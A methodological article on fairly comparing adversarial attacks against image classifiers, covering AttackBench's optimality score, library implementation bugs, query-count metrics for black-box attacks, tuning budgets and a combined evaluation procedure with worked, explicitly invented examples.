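Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the pooled best fools the model on every image. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the pooled best. An attack that matches the pooled best on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds scores 0.

The area A is just an average distance. Images that the model already got wrong count as 0, and images on which the attack failed or needed more than ε₀ count as ε₀. That makes a small case easy to work out by hand. Suppose two invented attacks, P and Q, run on four images that the model classifies correctly, with distances in units of 1/255:

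| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Pooled best | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The pooled best needs a limit of 6 to fool the model on all four images, so ε₀ = 6. P's distance of 8 counts as 6, which gives P an average of 3.5. Q's average is 3.75 and the pooled best's is 3. P therefore scores (6 − 3.5)/(6 − 3) = 0.83, and Q scores 0.75.

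### The best attack depends on the pool

One objection is that the pooled best is only as good as the attacks in the pool. Suppose someone adds an attack R that needs distances of 2, 2, 3 and 3. The pooled best becomes 1, 1, 3 and 3, and ε₀ falls to 3. P's score drops from 0.83 to 0.50 while Q's stays at 0.75, so Q now leads even though neither attack has changed. P's advantage was on image 3, at distances between 4 and 6, which the score no longer covers.

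If ε₀ stays the same, adding a new attack can't change the ranking of the existing attacks on a single model, because it changes the denominator equally for all of them. It can still change their ranking by average over several models, since the denominator may change on one model and not on another.

The dependence on ε₀ is awkward because the hardest image determines ε₀. If P and Q needed distances of 80 and 60 on image 4, their scores without R would be 0.99 and 0.98, even though their distances on the other three images were the same as before. Choosing ε₀ in advance, as the largest perturbation anyone cares about, would solve both problems.

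Cinà and colleagues partly answer the objection by pooling over 100 implementations, where a typical paper compares a handful of attacks and doesn't pool them. They also store every distance, so they can add a new attack and update all the scores without rerunning the old ones. This works well for ranking known attacks, but it doesn't make the pooled best a reliable estimate of the true smallest perturbation. Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so on a model with masked gradients they could all miss small perturbations that work, much as PGD did on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues under an L2 limit.

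The pool is also much smaller for some distance measures than for others. On CIFAR-10, it has 42 implementations for L2 but only six for L0, which counts how many numbers in the image change. With so few implementations, a leading attack supplies most of the pooled best results, so it is scored largely against itself. Leaving each attack out of the pool when scoring it would show how much this affects its score.

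### What the ranking shows

Cinà and colleagues report testing 20 attacks in 102 implementations and running 815 experiments. The runs they list add up to only 650, with 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet. They left some implementations out of the ImageNet runs because these had done badly on CIFAR-10.

The table gives the two highest scores in each category, as percentages. L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. "Targeted Auto-PGD" aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

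| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| L2 | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1 |
| L-infinity | targeted Auto-PGD 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5 | targeted Auto-PGD 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

Only σ-zero has a large lead. The other first-place attacks lead by small margins, and the table has no confidence intervals, so it is more useful for finding a group of strong attacks than for choosing a winner. Members of the AttackBench team also developed σ-zero and DDN. The results still deserve weight because the code is public, but a ranking by people with no attack in it would be more convincing.

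The benchmark's results are strong evidence against relying on success rates alone. With no limit on the perturbation, the one-step fast gradient method fooled the CIFAR-10 models on 97.7 percent of images in the L1 test, but its optimality was only 28.0 percent because it made far larger changes than necessary.

Averaging an attack's results over several models can hide its failure on one of them. Under L-infinity limits, the original version of the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) scored 95.4 and 98.1 percent on two of the defended CIFAR-10 models, but only 0.8 percent on a third, whose defence works by obscuring gradients. A researcher testing a new defence needs to know about that failure.

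Attacks that make the same number of calls can also differ in running time. In the L1 test on ImageNet, Auto-PGD beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took 1,086 seconds, compared with 339 for PDPGD. Cinà and colleagues attribute the extra time to Auto-PGD's original code and to the search over ε.

### The same attack in different libraries

Some of the largest gaps in AttackBench are between versions of the same attack. In the L1 test on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9 percent, while the version in the software library ART scored 25.6 percent. By default, ART's version starts from five random points and the original from one. The extra starts use up the call budget before the search reaches small perturbations. They might be harmless or even useful without a cap, so the low score reflects this default under this budget, not ART's code in general.

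A gap on ImageNet is harder to explain. Cinà and colleagues report that Auto-PGD scored 97.0 percent under L-infinity limits in the library AdvLib and 39.1 percent in its original version. They note that the two versions maximise different measures of the model's error. But the same two versions scored about equally on CIFAR-10, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the gap unless it matters much more with 1,000 classes. They also report a similar gap under L2 limits, but their results table lists the two versions as performing alike there.

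Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack waste part of the budget by calculating the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward calls when one would be enough.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, of which they describe three:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch fools the model at the start.
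- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks can look up a class that doesn't exist, which stops the whole batch.
- The L0 version of FMN in the library Foolbox can crash when it moves an image back inside the limit.

An attack can fail without crashing, which is harder to notice. TorchAttacks's version of Auto-PGD made one forward call per image and no backward calls, so it can't have attacked anything. Its 5.2 percent success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 model in the L2 test is presumably just the model's ordinary error rate. By the formula, its optimality should be 0, but the appendix to the extended version lists 66.2 percent for that model and between 56 and 71 percent for the other models shown. Some published scores for failed attacks must therefore be wrong, and readers should check the success rate and the number of calls before trusting a middling score.

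### Success against the number of queries

AttackBench holds the number of model calls fixed and varies the perturbation. For black-box attacks, where each query may cost money or attract attention, researchers more often hold the perturbation limit fixed and plot the share of images attacked successfully within q queries. If one attack's curve is higher everywhere, that attack is better at every query budget tested. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget, as it did for the jailbreaks BoN and TAP.

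Many papers replace the curve with an average number of queries per success, which can mislead badly. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images with 100 queries each. A second attack succeeds on the same 60 with 80 queries each, and on another 30 with 900 each. The second attack is better on all 90 images, but it averages 353 queries per success while the first averages 100. Its average is higher because it includes the 30 harder images on which the first attack failed.

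Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, address this problem by also averaging over the images that the weakest baseline successfully attacked. Their attack moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, first in large blocks and then in smaller ones, and keeps the flips that raise the model's error. They compared it with NES and Bandits, which use queries to estimate the gradient. The table shows untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

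| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 603 |
| Moon and colleagues | 98.5% | 722 | 376 |

If Bandits solved every image NES did, its other successes averaged about 3,400 queries each, which raised its overall average from 603 to 1,030. The attacks rank the same in both columns, but the gaps between them can change a lot. At ε = 0.01, the new attack used 8 percent fewer queries than Bandits when each attack was averaged over its own successes, and 19 percent fewer when both were averaged over the images NES solved.

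Averaging queries over the images that a reference attack solved works only if that attack is the weakest. In the targeted test, NES succeeded on 99.7 percent of images and Bandits on 92.3 percent, yet Moon and colleagues averaged over NES's successes. Bandits' average of 26,421 queries leaves out the images it failed on, while the new attack's average of 7,371 includes most of them. Averaging over the images that every attack solved would avoid this problem but leave out hard images, so papers also have to report success rates.

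Another option is to count each failure as using the full query budget. For the ImageNet results above, that gives an average of about 3,300 queries for NES, 1,490 for Bandits and 860 for the new attack. This average is the area between the success curve and 100 percent, which makes it the counterpart of AttackBench's average distance, with queries in place of perturbation size. It uses every image, but the result can depend mostly on the cap. In the CIFAR-10 test, where the cap was 20,000 queries and the new attack solved 48 percent of images, failures would make up about 94 percent of its average.

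A query curve also applies to only one perturbation limit. Moon and colleagues repeated the untargeted ImageNet test at three limits, and their attack's lead over Bandits in success rate grew from 3.6 percentage points at ε = 0.05 to 8.9 percentage points at ε = 0.01.

*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) combines several of these safeguards. Its method fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next change. Suwandi and Yin gave it and eight rivals the same starting points and budgets, counted each failed attack as having used the full budget, and compared the results with a paired test over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, GRAPE needed 341 queries and the best rival needed 1,123.

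Their success curves are less precise because they cover only 50 images per dataset, which gives a success rate near 50 percent a standard error of about 7 points. The perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, more than six times the 8/255 that Moon and colleagues used, so the ranking may not hold for small perturbations.

### Tuning as part of the budget

Suwandi and Yin also list a step size for GRAPE ten times larger than the one for MPD, the competing method it most closely builds on. They credit GRAPE's advantage mainly to a better choice of direction, but some of it may come from longer steps. Equal query budgets can't rule this out, because the step sizes were fixed before the first query.

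Counting trials is one way to control for tuning. In their CIFAR-10 test, Moon and colleagues searched grids of 135 combinations of settings each for NES and Bandits. Their own attack has one setting, the initial block size, and its results on ImageNet changed little when they varied that size.

Giving attacks the same number of tuning trials doesn't treat them quite equally, because some have more settings to tune. Someone who has to tune an attack before using it should count that difficulty against it. To find the most an attack can do, an evaluator should keep tuning until the results stop improving and report how many trials that took.

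Automatic tuning at least removes the researcher's own judgement from the search. HO-FMN, the tuned version of FMN discussed earlier, works as follows:

1. Run the attack at eight settings spread over the allowed range, and record the median perturbation for each.
2. Fit a model that predicts the median at untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Run the setting with the largest expected improvement, add the result to the data and fit the model again.
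4. Stop after 32 trials and keep the setting with the smallest median.

Tuning all twelve versions of FMN this way takes 384 trials per target model, and a new model needs a new search.

The tuning objective should also match the final comparison. Mura and colleagues tuned for the smallest median perturbation, which was about 11/255 to 13/255 on the CIFAR-10 models, but then compared success rates with Auto-PGD at 8/255. The setting with the best median isn't necessarily the best at a smaller limit, which may be one reason the top-ranked version on the tuning images was often not the best on the test images.

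A different approach is to design attacks that need no tuning. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to test defences. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB and the black-box Square attack, and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Everyone runs it with the same settings, so a defence can't look strong just because its developers tuned the attack badly. Auto-PGD was still a standard baseline in 2025, as the HO-FMN and AttackBench experiments show.

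In a "parameter-free" attack, someone other than the user has already chosen the settings. Auto-PGD still has a number of starts, and AttackBench shows how much that number can matter. AutoAttack takes the best result of four attacks, so comparing it with a single attack is again a comparison between unequal numbers of tries. Mura and colleagues avoided that comparison for this reason.

AutoAttack also gives the success rate at only one perturbation limit, so a full curve requires more runs. Mura and colleagues needed about 20 seconds to find the smallest perturbations by running Auto-PGD at five successive limits, and about 5 seconds with FMN, not counting FMN's much slower tuning.

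### A combined procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of these protocols. None of the papers proposes all of it.

1. Fix the target models, the aim, the fidelity measure and the maximum number of calls per input. Split the inputs into a calibration set and a test set. Check any library version of an attack against the original code.
2. Tune every attack on the calibration set with the same number of trials, and calibrate each one to the same fidelity. Use the quantity that the comparison will report as the tuning objective.
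3. Freeze the settings. Run every attack K times on each test input, with the same cap on calls and the same rule for choosing among successful results.
4. Record the success, fidelity and number of calls for every run. If an automatic judge decides what counts as a success, have people check a sample for each attack.
5. Report the single-draw success rate, averaged over all K runs, and the best-of-K rate.
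6. Plot success against calls and success against fidelity.
7. Give a paired interval for each difference between two attacks.

A paired interval uses the difference between the two attacks' results on each input. If the n differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the 95 percent interval is roughly d ± 1.96·s/√n. Pairing accounts for the fact that the same inputs tend to be hard for both attacks.

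Suppose a researcher applies the procedure to two attacks, V and W. She tunes each with 30 trials on 500 calibration images, targeting 90 percent fidelity. She then runs each attack ten times on 1,000 test images, with 200 calls per run. The finished images have 89.6 percent fidelity for V and 90.3 percent for W.

| | V | W | V minus W, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-draw success | 52% | 61% | −9.0 points (−11.5 to −6.5) |
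| Best-of-10 success | 93% | 78% | +15.0 points (+12.3 to +17.7) |

The first interval assumes that the difference in success rate per image has a standard deviation of 40 points. The second comes from the 210 images on which the attacks differ, of which V alone solves 180 and W alone solves 30. Both intervals exclude zero, so W is better with one run and V with ten. V's fidelity is 0.7 points lower, but even if each point of fidelity were worth two points of success, that would explain only 1.4 points of V's 15-point lead.

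The average number of calls up to the first success depends heavily on which images count:

| Images included | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own successes | 520 | 305 |
| The 750 images that both solved | 410 | 290 |
| All images, with failures counted as 2,000 calls | 624 | 678 |

W is faster on the images that both attacks solve, though by a smaller margin than in the first row. V is slightly ahead in the last row because it fails on 70 images, while W fails on 220. Reporting only one of these rows could make either attack look better, depending on the row.

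It would also be worth testing W with a single run of 2,000 calls. W gains little from restarts, so ten runs of 200 calls may be a poor use of the same budget. If the single run raised W's success rate to 84 percent, V's lead at that budget would shrink from 15 points to 9.
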